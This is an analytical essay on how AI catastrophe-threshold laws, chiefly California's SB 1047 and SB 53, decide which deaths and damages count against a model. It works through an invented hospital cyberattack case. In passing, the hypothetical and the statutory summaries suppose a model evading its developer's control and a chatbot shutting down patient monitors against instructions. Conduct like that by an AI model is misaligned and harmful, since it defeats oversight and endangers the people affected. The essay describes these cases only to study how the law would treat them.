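# Attributing deaths and damage to an AI model under catastrophe thresholds

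## Why a casualty threshold needs a rule about causes

Some laws and company policies on artificial intelligence contain a threshold clause, which sets the number of deaths or the dollar amount of damage at which their rules begin to apply. The clause in California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) applies when a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, and a developer's handling of an AI model would "materially contribute" to that harm. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on September 29, 2025, effective January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin's briefing *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). He had earlier vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, whose clause covered harm "caused or materially enabled" by a model.

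Other states have followed California. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also lists New York and Illinois as states with frontier AI laws that cover safety frameworks and incident reports. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. In *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, Morrison Foerster interprets the act's definition of catastrophic risk as the same as California's.

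Model weights are the numbers in a model that training adjusts and that help determine how it turns an input into an output. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), an archived copy of the vetoed bill, defines fine-tuning as adjusting the weights of an already trained model by exposing it to additional data. The statute in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning by its developer. A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained or begun to train such a model. Some duties apply only to large frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

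A regulator cannot apply a casualty threshold without a rule for deciding how many of an incident's deaths count against the model. The same threshold of 50 deaths would produce very different results under different rules. If the rule counted every death in any incident where the culprit had used the model, a poisoner's victims would all count against a chatbot that had only translated a train timetable for him. If it counted only deaths that the model caused unaided, hardly any would count, since a person usually sets the aim and other tools usually do part of the work.

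People who summarise these clauses tend to keep the number and omit the causal words. *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's official analysis for a hearing on the bill, has a synopsis that describes catastrophic risks as those that "would result in" more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The full definition on the next page includes contribution and serious injury, which the synopsis leaves out. A model can contribute to a result it would not have caused alone, and a reader of the synopsis could reasonably think the law did not cover such a case.

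The casualty threshold also varies from text to text, sometimes within one company. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 fatalities or $1 billion in property losses from a single incident. OpenAI (2026) published it on May 28 to explain how its practices align with California's law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The April 2025 version of the company's older *Preparedness Framework* defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising this older policy, so that definition may change. An incident that killed 60 people would exceed the first framework's fatality threshold but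 fall far short of the second's. Under either framework, someone would still have to decide which deaths to attribute to the model.

### Before release and after the event

Before release, a developer uses the threshold clause to judge whether a model poses a catastrophic risk. Nobody has died yet, so answering the causal question means forecasting attacks and accidents that may never happen. Under SB 53, a large frontier developer must publish a framework, which must cover how it assesses whether a model has capabilities that could pose such a risk and how it reviews those assessments when deciding whether to deploy. It must also publish summaries of the assessments by the time it releases a new frontier model. SB 53 does not itself forbid the release of a dangerous model, but the state can penalise a developer for breaking its own framework.

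Even at this stage, the judgment depends on comparing a world with the model to a world without it. One of the risk tiers in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers a model that can give novices meaningful "counterfactual assistance" towards known biological or chemical threats, measured against unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. A model that adds a great deal to the tools of 2021 may add much less to those of 2026, when other models are on the market. OpenAI also says that, as a precaution, it has treated models as past a capability threshold when it could not rule out that they had reached it, even without direct evidence that they had.

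After people have died, authorities use the same clause to decide whether the developer had to report the event, whether it should pay a penalty, or whether victims can recover damages. "We could not rule it out" is a good reason to add safeguards before release, but not to fine anyone afterward. The evidence also changes, from tests on a population of hypothetical users to the records of one incident.

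SB 53 requires a developer to report critical safety incidents, which include harm that results when a catastrophic risk materialises. The developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. If it discovers an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. Fifteen days may be too few to learn which patients died because of a hospital outage, let alone what part a chatbot played. The developer may amend its report later, but it still needs an initial view of the cause to know whether it has anything to report.

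Developers must also report some incidents that harm far fewer than 50 people. A theft of model weights that results in one death is a critical safety incident, and so is a loss of control that causes one injury. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators narrowed certain categories late in the bill's passage to incidents that actually result in harm. The amendment reduced what developers have to report, but it also made the duty to report depend on a finding about causes in some cases where an earlier draft could have applied without one.

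How much a mistake about causes matters depends on what the reports are for. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, describes SB 53 as a way of generating evidence about AI risks for future policy, and lists the triage of incident information among the choices California still has to get right. If the reports are meant to provide evidence, a strict causal test would exclude the doubtful cases from which the state might learn most. A loose test would give a small office too many reports of incidents where a model was merely present. For reporting alone, the loose test looks like the smaller error, but that reasoning does not extend to penalties or damages.

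Penalties under SB 53 are modest and indirect. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large frontier developer that fails to report an incident, makes a materially false statement or departs from its own framework. A developer that fails to report an incident is penalized for the missing report, regardless of how many people died. Victims' families must bring their claims under ordinary law, which SB 53 leaves in place. The state's role may grow. *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (Random Lengths News, 2026) covers recommendations Newsom released on November 18 that would expand incident reporting and let the state order the immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency.

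A broad causal test can favour the developer over the public when a law limits liability for large disasters. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) describes two rival bills before the Illinois legislature in April 2026. SB 3444, which OpenAI supported, would have shielded frontier developers from liability for the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or for more than $1 billion in property damage, unless they had caused the incident intentionally or recklessly. SB 3261, which Anthropic supported, set the threshold at 50 people and tied it to incident reports. A developer benefits under SB 3261 if the toll attributed to its model stays low, but once many people have died, it benefits under SB 3444 if that toll is high enough to trigger the shield. The same company could therefore argue for a narrow causal test in one proceeding and a broad one in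 another. Experts told Munis that SB 3444 was unlikely to pass.

SB 1047 came closer than SB 53 to addressing the problem of proof. The version that AGORA archived required developers to take reasonable care, before release, to ensure that critical harms could be "accurately and reliably attributed" to their model and to copies and modified versions of it. SB 53 has no such requirement, although it has a clause that nobody can apply after an event without attributing the harm. It does not ensure that the records needed for that attribution will exist.

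### Cause, responsibility and count

A threshold clause combines three decisions, and arguments about AI harm often go wrong because people try to settle one decision with reasons that apply to another.

A model is a factual cause of a harm if it in fact played the required part in it. The most familiar of several legal tests for this is the but-for test, under which a factor is a cause if the harm would not have happened without it. Whether a model passes depends on evidence about what the attacker asked, what the model gave him, and what he could have managed without it. The test does not consider blame, so even the company that supplied electricity to the attacker's flat may well pass it.

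Nobody would hold that company liable, so legal responsibility has to be decided separately. The question is whether the law should hold the developer responsible for the part its model played. Other people's actions usually come between the developer's and the deaths. A user chose to attack, and someone else may have altered the model or stolen it. "The attacker did it, not the software" is an argument about responsibility, and it doesn't change whether the model factually contributed to the deaths. Legal responsibility can also depend on fault. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that with highly dangerous activities the state of mind behind the harm typically does not matter, and she thought the Illinois shield set the bar for developers very low. Her objection is about who should be responsible for a harm once its cause is established.

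The statute's wording also bears on responsibility. SB 53 asks whether the developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of the model contributes to the harm, while OpenAI's paraphrase asks whether the model does. Usually the two go together, but a description of the model's output would miss a developer's failure to store the weights securely.

The remaining decision is how many losses to count. Even when a model played a real part and its developer may fairly have to answer for it, the parties can disagree over whether to count all the deaths or only a share. Some counting rules don't concern causes. SB 53 does not treat a fall in the value of equity as damage to property, so a $2 billion fall in a company's share value caused by an attack adds nothing towards the $1 billion threshold. SB 53 also counts serious injuries alongside deaths, whereas OpenAI's summary of its threshold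 mentions only fatalities. An incident with 30 dead and 40 seriously injured would therefore exceed the statute's threshold but not OpenAI's as summarised.

### An invented case

This case and its figures are fictional. An attacker disables a hospital network, and 60 patients die. The threshold is more than 50 deaths. The attacker used chatbot A, model B and an ordinary scanning tool with no AI in it. Model B is open-weight, meaning anyone can download its weights, and a third party made it by fine-tuning model C.

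Attackers of his skill succeed at the following rates:

| Help from AI | Rate of success |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| Chatbot A alone | 25% |
| Model B alone | 25% |
| A and B together | 30% |

The rates describe a group of attackers, so they do not show whether this man would have succeeded without AI. The separate gains also can't be added together, because A and B each raise the rate by 15 percentage points alone but by only 20 when used together.

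Three parties might be held responsible for a model here: the developer of A, the third party that made B, and the developer of C, whose own product the attacker never used. Each can blame someone else, including the attacker.

The threshold in this case is simpler than those in force. SB 53, for instance, covers a cyberattack only if the model carries it out with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, so an attack by a man using a chatbot may not qualify. Using only a number makes the causal questions easier to see. The death toll of 60 is also close to the threshold, which requires more than 50 deaths, so excluding ten for any reason would leave the threshold unmet.

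## California's SB 1047: harm "caused or materially enabled" by a model

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 on February 7, 2024, and legislators amended it ten times before both houses passed it at the end of August. Governor Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024, according to the legislation tracker FastDemocracy, so it never bound any developer. He signed SB 53 exactly a year later. SB 1047's drafts are still useful because they show legislators trying several ways to connect a model to a disaster and running into the difficulties of each.

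### The four kinds of critical harm

SB 1047's threshold clause is its definition of "critical harm". The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the official print of the final text, lists four kinds of harm "caused or materially enabled" by a covered model or a derivative of one. Covered models included those trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million.

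One kind of harm the bill covers is mass casualties that result when someone makes or uses a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. This clause sets no dollar threshold for damage, so a radiological attack that closed a port for a year but killed nobody would have to qualify under another clause.

Cyberattacks on critical infrastructure count if they cause mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. The model must either conduct the attack or provide "precise instructions" for it. Critical infrastructure means systems whose loss would debilitate security, the economy, public health or safety in California.

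The same two thresholds apply to harm from a model's own conduct when the model acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a crime if a human did it. The crime must be one that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence, or the soliciting or aiding of such a crime.

Finally, a general clause covers other grave harms to public safety and security of "comparable severity". It does not specify what part the model must play, beyond causing or materially enabling the harm.

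The bill defines 15 terms but not "mass casualties", so a regulator would have had to decide whether 20 deaths were enough, and whether injured people counted, as they do in the ordinary meaning of "casualties". The $500 million figure is more precise, and the bill adjusts it for inflation from 2026. But the bill has no equivalent of SB 53's rule on falls in equity value, so the parties could still have argued over what "damage" included.

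The bill does not define "materially enabled" either. In ordinary English, a model causes a harm when its own actions bring it about, and enables a harm when it gives someone else the means to cause it. "Materially" suggests that trivial help is not enough, but the bill does not set a minimum.

The bill's definition excludes three kinds of harm. The first is harm from information in a covered model's output that an ordinary person could reasonably find in public sources other than a covered model. The second is harm from a covered model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to that software's ability to cause or materially enable the harm. The third is harm that the developer's creation, storage, use or release of the model neither caused nor materially enabled.

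### Duties before release and penalties afterward

Before releasing a covered model, a developer had to assess whether the model was "reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm". The developer also had to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put suitable safeguards in place.

A separate provision, reproduced in AGORA's copy of the bill, banned release if there was an "unreasonable risk" that the model or a derivative would cause or materially enable a critical harm. A developer whose assessment found that its model could plan a serious cyberattack could therefore still release it if safeguards made the remaining risk reasonable. The bill gives no probability at which a risk becomes unreasonable. Applying the ban therefore required uncertain judgments about both how much help would be material and how likely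 that help was to lead to a critical harm.

The bill does not use the causal phrase consistently. Its provision on testing procedures refers to the risk of "causing or enabling" a critical harm, without "materially". Read alone, that provision would require developers to look for even slight help. The omission probably makes little difference, because a harm that a model enabled only slightly does not meet the definition of critical harm.

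The penalty provision uses a different causal test. The Attorney General could seek a civil penalty for a violation of the act that "causes" death, bodily harm, harm to property or theft, or that creates an imminent risk to public safety. The provision omits the casualty threshold and the words "materially enabled". One death would be enough, but the state would have to show that the developer's violation caused it, which is harder than showing that the model caused or materially enabled it.

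Suppose a developer tested its model properly but failed to keep the records, and a terrorist later used the model to build a weapon that killed people. The model may have materially enabled the deaths, but the missing records did not cause them, because the attack would have happened even if the developer had kept them. A developer that skipped the tests would be in a weaker position, though it could still argue that the tests would have found nothing.

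A first violation could bring a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and later violations up to 30 percent. For a training run that cost $100 million, the limits would be $10 million and $30 million, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53. The Attorney General could also seek damages and injunctions.

The bill required developers to report, within 72 hours, any incident that "demonstrably increases the risk" of a critical harm through one of four routes, including theft of the model's weights and unauthorised use of the model to cause or materially enable such a harm. No one had to have died, so the state could have received a report without first deciding which deaths, if any, to attribute to the model.

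### How the wording changed

Early drafts did contain a comparison with a world without the model. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis for an April 2 hearing, describes the March 20 version, which relied on the term "hazardous capability". A model had such a capability if people could use it to enable a listed harm that would have been "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model".

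Because of the article "a", the comparison removes every covered model from the world, not just the one under examination. If two companies sold equally dangerous models, neither could defend itself by saying that the attacker would have used the other's product, a defense that might have cleared both under a test that removed one model at a time.

The text put forward for a June 18 hearing dropped the comparison. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the analysis for that hearing, explains why using the example of an autonomous robot that goes on a stabbing spree. The robot's creator could just as easily have picked up a knife, so the killings would not have been significantly more difficult without the model. With the comparison in place, the bill might not have covered them. Wiener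 and the bill's sponsors told the committee they had meant to exempt only information that people could easily find elsewhere.

The committee's amendments replaced the comparison with an exclusion for publicly accessible information. The committee called this exclusion imperfect and noted that it did not deal with information that another advanced AI had put online. Wiener agreed to keep working on the wording, and the Assembly amended the bill on June 20.

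The robot example shows a weakness in the old test, which was based on how much harder a harm would be to cause without the model, not on what actually caused it. The amendment could have fixed this by dropping the comparison only for cases where the model itself acts, and keeping it where a person uses the model's help. Instead, the proposed definition covered all harms "caused or enabled" by a model, with no indication of how much help was enough.

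"Materially" was added to the definition later in the summer. It is missing from the text proposed for June 18 but appears in the August 22 version, which the California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024) shows alongside the final bill. The word most likely came from a package of amendments that Wiener accepted in mid-August. Nathan Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* lists the limit to harms "caused or materially enabled by a developer" among the package's clarifications. Calvin was senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors.

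| Version in 2024 | Link between model and harm | Comparison or exclusions |
|---|---|---|
| March 20 | Model can be used "to enable" the harm | Harm must be significantly more difficult without access to a covered model |
| June 5 | Model can be used "to enable" the harm | Same comparison, but only with covered models that had not qualified for an exemption |
| Proposed for June 18 | Harm "caused or enabled" by the model | No comparison; excludes publicly accessible information |
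| August 22 and final | Harm "caused or materially enabled" by the model | No comparison; three exclusions |

The June 5 version exempted developers who could give reasonable assurance, before training, that a model would have no hazardous capability. The committee also removed this exemption, partly because it required developers to assess a model that did not yet exist.

The cyberattack clause became narrower over the same months. In March it covered cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused at least $500 million of damage, and the June proposal added mass casualties. Neither version specified what the model had to contribute to the attack. By August 22 the clause required the model to conduct the attack or provide precise instructions for it. This change probably excluded more cyberattacks than the word "materially" did, because a court can recognise precise instructions more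 easily than it can measure how important someone's help was.

In the March version, the clause on a model's own conduct covered anything that would be a crime if a human did it. The June proposal narrowed this to serious or violent felonies, and the final text widened it to any crime in the Penal Code that requires at least recklessness or gross negligence. The final text also relaxed the condition that the model act "autonomously", so that it need only act with limited human oversight, intervention or supervision.

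### How far "enabled" could reach

General-purpose tools can help people who intend harm. A word processor helps a blackmailer write a letter, and a chatbot helps a terrorist when it fixes his spreadsheet. If any help counts as enabling, a developer's liability depends on what its users intend.

The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, objected to a requirement that developers be able to shut their models down. In a passage that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes, the chamber warned that developers might be liable for downstream uses they could not control. It argued that "liability should rest with the user who intended to do harm", since a developer could not foresee or block every harmful use. The committee responded by limiting the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control, but it kept the word "enabled".

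The chamber's argument is about who should be responsible, so it would still have force if everyone agreed that the model had helped. But the chamber overstates how automatic the developer's liability would have been, particularly under the final bill. The state would have had to prove a violation, and the central duties required only reasonable care. The chamber's worry was more serious in June, when the bill still required "reasonable assurance" that a model would not pose an unreasonable risk. Developers can also help prevent harm by testing a model and restricting access to it, which matters because a user who intends to kill has no reason to take precautions.

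Supporters relied partly on tort law, under which people sue for injuries. The Senate Judiciary Committee noted that California law already made people responsible for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care. On this view, the bill added duties to test and plan, but its basic standard of conduct was already familiar.

Calvin applied the same reasoning to the words "caused or materially enabled." In his example, a malicious actor modifies a safe model until it is highly dangerous. He argued that if that person could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch, and the developer's model did not help, ordinary tort law would not treat the developer as having caused or materially enabled the harm. He wrote that the amendment made clear there was no intention to override that standard.

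Calvin's example answers the easiest case, since few people would hold a developer responsible for a model that made no difference. It gives no guidance on cases more likely to be disputed, such as a model that saved an attacker three months or raised his chance of success from small to moderate. It also brings back a comparison with a world without the model, two months after the committee had removed a similar comparison from the bill. The comparison now appeared in a sponsor's explanation, which a court might consult but would not have to follow.

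The requirement of reasonable care limits what a developer must do, but it doesn't specify how much a model must contribute before a harm counts, either. The ban on release was phrased in terms of unreasonable risk rather than care, so even a careful developer could in principle have broken it.

The exclusion for public information gave developers more definite protection, although people disagreed about how much. In the LessWrong discussion of *My takes on SB 1047*, one contributor pointed out that a developer could still be liable for publicly available information if an ordinary person could not reasonably have obtained it. Calvin said this was deliberate and gave the example of a model that combines obscure virology papers into a usable weapon. A contributor to the discussion of *Guide to SB 1047* wanted to exempt anything a human expert could provide, perhaps only for cyberattacks, because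 some people can already write computer viruses. That proposal would have protected developers in many of the cases that the cyberattack clause was meant to cover, since a model that gives an unskilled attacker an expert's abilities can be dangerous even if it provides nothing an expert couldn't.

After the August amendments, SC Media's *Changes to controversial California AI safety bill fail to satisfy critics* reported that opponents still found the bill too vague. Members of Congress also complained to Newsom that it focused on hypothetical mass casualties rather than more immediate problems such as misinformation and nonconsensual deepfakes. The complaint about vagueness is fair of the threshold clause, which did not define "mass casualties", "materially enabled" or "comparable severity". But a fixed measure of material help, such as a percentage increase in an attacker's success, would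 have required evidence that developers may not have been able to produce for rare and catastrophic events.

### Anthropic's letter, the August amendments and the veto

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, proposed changes to the bill in a July 23 letter from its state and local policy lead, Hank Dempsey, to Assemblymember Buffy Wicks. According to the Los Angeles Times (2024), one change would have shifted the bill from enforcement before any harm towards holding companies responsible for causing catastrophes. The company signalled that it could support the bill if legislators amended it.

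The mid-August amendments restricted enforcement before harm but did not eliminate it. The March 20 version had already limited injunctions and damages to cases of harm or imminent danger, and Calvin explains that the amendments extended this limit to civil penalties. They also replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" and removed the Frontier Model Division, a proposed state office that would have overseen developers. They kept the pre-release assessment and the ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk. An injunction before any disaster also remained possible, though Calvin said California law would allow one only for wrongful acts that threatened irreparable injury.

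Anthropic's approach would have made the causal test more important. If the state had to wait for a catastrophe, its case would depend almost entirely on proving what the model or the developer contributed, whereas it could act on a missing safety plan without showing that anybody died because of it. The final bill combined the two approaches, with duties that applied before release and fines that usually required harm or imminent danger.

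Senate support for the bill fell despite the concessions. The Senate first passed it by 32 votes to 1, then agreed to the Assembly's amendments on August 29 by 30 to 9. Newsom vetoed the bill a month later, so no court or agency ever had to decide what "materially enabled" meant.

### The hospital attack under SB 1047

In the invented case, an attacker disables a hospital network with help from chatbot A and model B, and 60 patients die. If A is a covered model and gave the attacker commands, in order, for entering the network and shutting it down, then it provided precise instructions. The cyberattack clause could apply to A even though the attacker chose the target and carried out the attack himself.

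The developer of A could deny that one hospital's network is critical infrastructure, since the definition depends on effects on security or public health "in the state". It could also dispute that 60 deaths are mass casualties, though that argument seems weak. The exclusion for public information might apply if an ordinary person could reasonably have found the same commands online.

If A had instead explained only in general terms how hospitals organise their networks, the cyberattack clause would not apply to A, because it requires precise instructions. The state might then try the general clause on harms of comparable severity, which has no such requirement. A court could well reject that argument because it would make the limit on cyberattacks pointless, but the text does not rule it out.

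Even with precise instructions, the parties would disagree over whether the help was material. The state could say that A raises such an attacker's success rate from 10 to 25 percent. A's developer could reply that the man also had B, and that adding A to B raises the rate only from 25 to 30 percent. The March definition would have ruled out this reply if B was also a covered model, because it compared the harm with a world where the attacker had no covered model. The final text does not specify a comparison.

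If the state won on all these points, the 60 deaths would be a critical harm, but A's developer might still owe no penalty. The Attorney General would also have to show that the developer had violated the act and that the violation had caused deaths or an imminent danger. A developer that had tested A carefully, installed reasonable safeguards and had good grounds to consider the remaining risk reasonable might not have violated the act.

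## SB 53 and later US texts: harm to which a model will "materially contribute"

SB 53 keeps SB 1047's basic plan, which combines a number of victims with a description of what the model did. It replaces "caused or materially enabled" with "materially contribute", and its description of the model's conduct is narrower. The new term is "catastrophic risk". In AGORA's copy of the enacted text, a risk must meet all of these conditions:

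- The risk is foreseeable and material.
- It comes from a developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model.
- That activity will "materially contribute" to harm on a large scale, with more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or property damage or loss above $1 billion.
- The harm arises from a single incident.
- In that incident, the model does one of the things on a short list.

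The list covers expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also covers conduct by a model with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" that is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. The last item is a model evading the control of its developer or user.

"Material" qualifies the risk, and "materially" qualifies the contribution. A one-in-a-billion chance that a model will design and release a virus unaided is probably too small to be a material risk, even though the model's contribution would be total. If a model will almost certainly correct the spelling in some terrorist's notes, its contribution is likely but trivial.

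A developer must report harm from a catastrophic risk only if the risk met the definition beforehand, which includes being foreseeable. If a freak failure killed 60 people, the developer could argue that this duty does not apply because nobody could have foreseen it. That argument would not help if the deaths resulted from a loss of control of the model, because the developer must report any death or injury from a loss of control, whether or not it was foreseeable.

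The developer's own "use" includes its use of models it has not released. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, large frontier developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

### What "materially contribute" could mean

SB 53 defines twelve terms, including "affiliate" and "property", but not "materially contribute". In ordinary English, something contributes to a result if it helps cause that result along with other things. "Contribute" seems broader than SB 1047's "enabled", since a lookout, for instance, contributes to a burglary without giving the burglar the means to commit it.

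Calvin's explanation of SB 1047's phrase relied on ordinary tort law, under which a model that made no difference to the harm would not count. A court could read SB 53 the same way, or borrow from English tort law, where "material contribution" has a settled use. The act does not require either approach. Morrison Foerster's comparison of the California and New York definitions doesn't resolve the question, because both laws can use the same phrase without explaining it.

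The act uses the phrase again when it excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model "did not materially contribute to the harm". This suggests that legislators wanted to exclude models that were merely present in a larger system, but it does not show how much a model must contribute for the harm to count.

Another exclusion provides a partial baseline by removing risks from information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. Foundation models include models too small to be frontier models, so a developer can't rely on this exclusion by showing that a rival's chatbot, or its own older and smaller one, would have given the same answer. SB 1047 ruled out only covered models as alternative sources.

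The exclusion also omits SB 1047's reference to what an ordinary person could reasonably find, so an obscure journal article might now count as a public source. But a model that combined several such articles into a usable weapon design might still fall outside the exclusion, because no public source would contain the information in a similar form. The comparison with public sources applies only to information, and SB 53 does not specify a baseline for actions a model takes itself, such as breaking into a network.

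The exclusion for lawful activity of the federal government applies however much the model contributed to the harm. If the military lawfully used a frontier model to plan a strike that killed 200 people, the deaths would not count, even if the model's contribution were obvious.

California has no regular procedure for clarifying "materially contribute". By January 2027, and every year after that, the Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but not that of "catastrophic risk", where the phrase appears. Incident reports must give the reasons an incident qualifies, so developers may have to explain in writing why they think a model materially contributed to a harm. But these reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the state's annual summary will contain only anonymised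 and aggregated information. Developers and officials could therefore settle on a working interpretation that the public never sees.

### How the definition changed between July and September 2025

The phrase "materially contribute" stayed the same during the bill's last months, but much of the definition around it changed. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a July 16 hearing, describes the July 8 version. The definition in the September 5 version became law.

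| Part of the definition | July 8 | September 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths and serious injuries | More than 100 people | More than 50 people |
| Financial loss | More than $1 billion in damage to "rights in money or property" | More than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it; falls in equity value do not count |
| Event | Single incident, scheme or course of conduct | Single incident |
| Models | Foundation models | Frontier models |
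| Cyberattacks | Conducting or assisting in one | Conducting one with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision |
| Other crimes | Extortion, theft, or a serious or violent felony, with limited human intervention | Murder, assault, extortion or theft, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision |

The September analysis from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists ways legislators had narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. One was to merge the separate term "dangerous capability" into the definition of catastrophic risk. The July version required only that the incident involve a model's capacity to do something dangerous, while the final text requires the model to be "doing" the listed thing.

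The committee's list also explains part of the change to financial losses. It includes the new exemption for falls in the value of equity. Opponents had reason to want this exemption because, under the July wording, an investor could have argued that a share is a right in property and that a fall in its price damages that right. The list does not separately mention the removal of "money".

The committee's list omits the drop from 100 people to 50, which is unsurprising because that change made the bill broader. Legislators may have accepted the lower number because the definition listed fewer kinds of conduct, though this is a guess. The committee's list also doesn't specifically mention the removal of "assist in a cyberattack", which fits only under a general item about "narrowing and refining various definitions". That removal probably excluded more attacks than any other amendment to the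 definition.

### The hospital attack under SB 53

Suppose chatbot A in the invented hospital case is a frontier model and its help was material. Under the July version, A would have assisted in a cyberattack, but the 60 deaths would have fallen short of the threshold of 100. Under the enacted version, the deaths exceed the threshold of 50, but A does not seem to have done anything on the list, because a man directed the attack.

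The wording supports this reading. Counsel Stack's copy of the codified section matches AGORA's, and in both, the condition about human oversight applies to cyberattacks as well as to the other crimes. Legislators also kept "assistance" for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons but removed "assist" for cyberattacks, so they evidently knew how to cover help given to a person.

The best argument against this reading is that the act's findings list "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking" among the legislature's concerns and refer to malicious uses of AI. Both phrases naturally describe people attacking others with a model's help. But courts normally use findings to interpret unclear words, and this argument would use them to add a kind of conduct that the definition leaves out.

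The state would have a stronger case if the attacker had given A one instruction and left it to work through the night, choosing its own route through the network. His oversight might then not have been "meaningful". A's developer could reply that the attacker's choice of the hospital was a meaningful intervention. SB 53 does not define "meaningful", so the result would depend on records of what the attacker decided and what he left to A.

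The item on evading control might also apply if the attacker told A to lock the billing records and A shut down patient monitors against his instructions. It fits less well if he tricked A into ignoring its developer's restrictions, because then he, rather than A, evaded the developer's control.

With the original facts, no amount of help from A would bring the attack within the definition. If the same man killed the same 60 patients with a chemical weapon, and A's expert-level assistance again raised his chance of success from 10 to 25 percent, the incident would be on the list regardless of his control over the attack.

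This gap affects developers' safety frameworks and whistleblower protection as well as the duty to report. A developer's published framework must deal with catastrophic risks, so SB 53 does not require it to address cyberattacks that people direct. The law also protects certain safety employees who warn of a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. An employee who warned that A was helping people attack hospitals might not qualify unless the warning also disclosed a breach of the act. California's general whistleblower law protects employees who disclose violations of law, but a product can be dangerous without violating any law.

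### New York, Illinois and Anthropic's draft

If Morrison Foerster is right that New York's amended RAISE Act has the same definition as SB 53, the hospital attack would fall outside it for the same reason. The 2025 version of the act had a separate clause on harm inflicted by an intervening person. Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that a draft federal bill from Anthropic would override SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, the Illinois law on frontier AI.

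Politico published that draft, the AEGIS Act, on October 16, 2026. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court in Washington for an order blocking the model. An independent evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to tell the department.

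California's SB 53 uses these numbers to determine which risks a developer must assess and disclose. The AEGIS draft uses the same numbers to limit when a court can stop a model. A high threshold could therefore leave a dangerous model running under the AEGIS draft, whereas in a disclosure law it leaves some dangers undisclosed.

Zvi Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes Nathan Calvin, now at the advocacy group Encode, who wrote that parts of the draft made him "viscerally angry". Calvin objected that the draft would take away state courts' powers to suspend dangerous models while making it very hard for the federal government to do so. Commerce would have to show why no alternative could prevent the catastrophe. The judge would have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, but the draft does not require the judge to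 consider the harm of leaving the model in use.

Calvin, who was concerned with the power to block models rather than the causal phrase, summarised catastrophic harm as killing more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. A judge who read the threshold that way might want evidence that the model itself would kill. Under California's wording, evidence that the developer's deployment of the model would materially contribute to the harm could be enough, and serious injuries would also count.

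The requirement about alternatives could bring back a comparison that the definition does not make. In the invented case, A's developer could again argue that A adds little for attackers who already have model B, and that the government should deal with B instead. B's developer could make the same argument about A. Either developer might persuade a judge not to block its model this way, without showing that the model contributed nothing.

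*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, by thezvi, reproduces a reply from Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs. Cimino wrote that the draft took its threshold "directly from existing standards in California law" and did not absolve companies of liability, but he thought it was probably time to reconsider the threshold. He also promised to revise the wording on state laws to make clear that states could still regulate matters such as a company's ability to shut down a model. He defended a meaningful standard of proof in court, but accepted that it must not be so high that the government could never use its power when needed.

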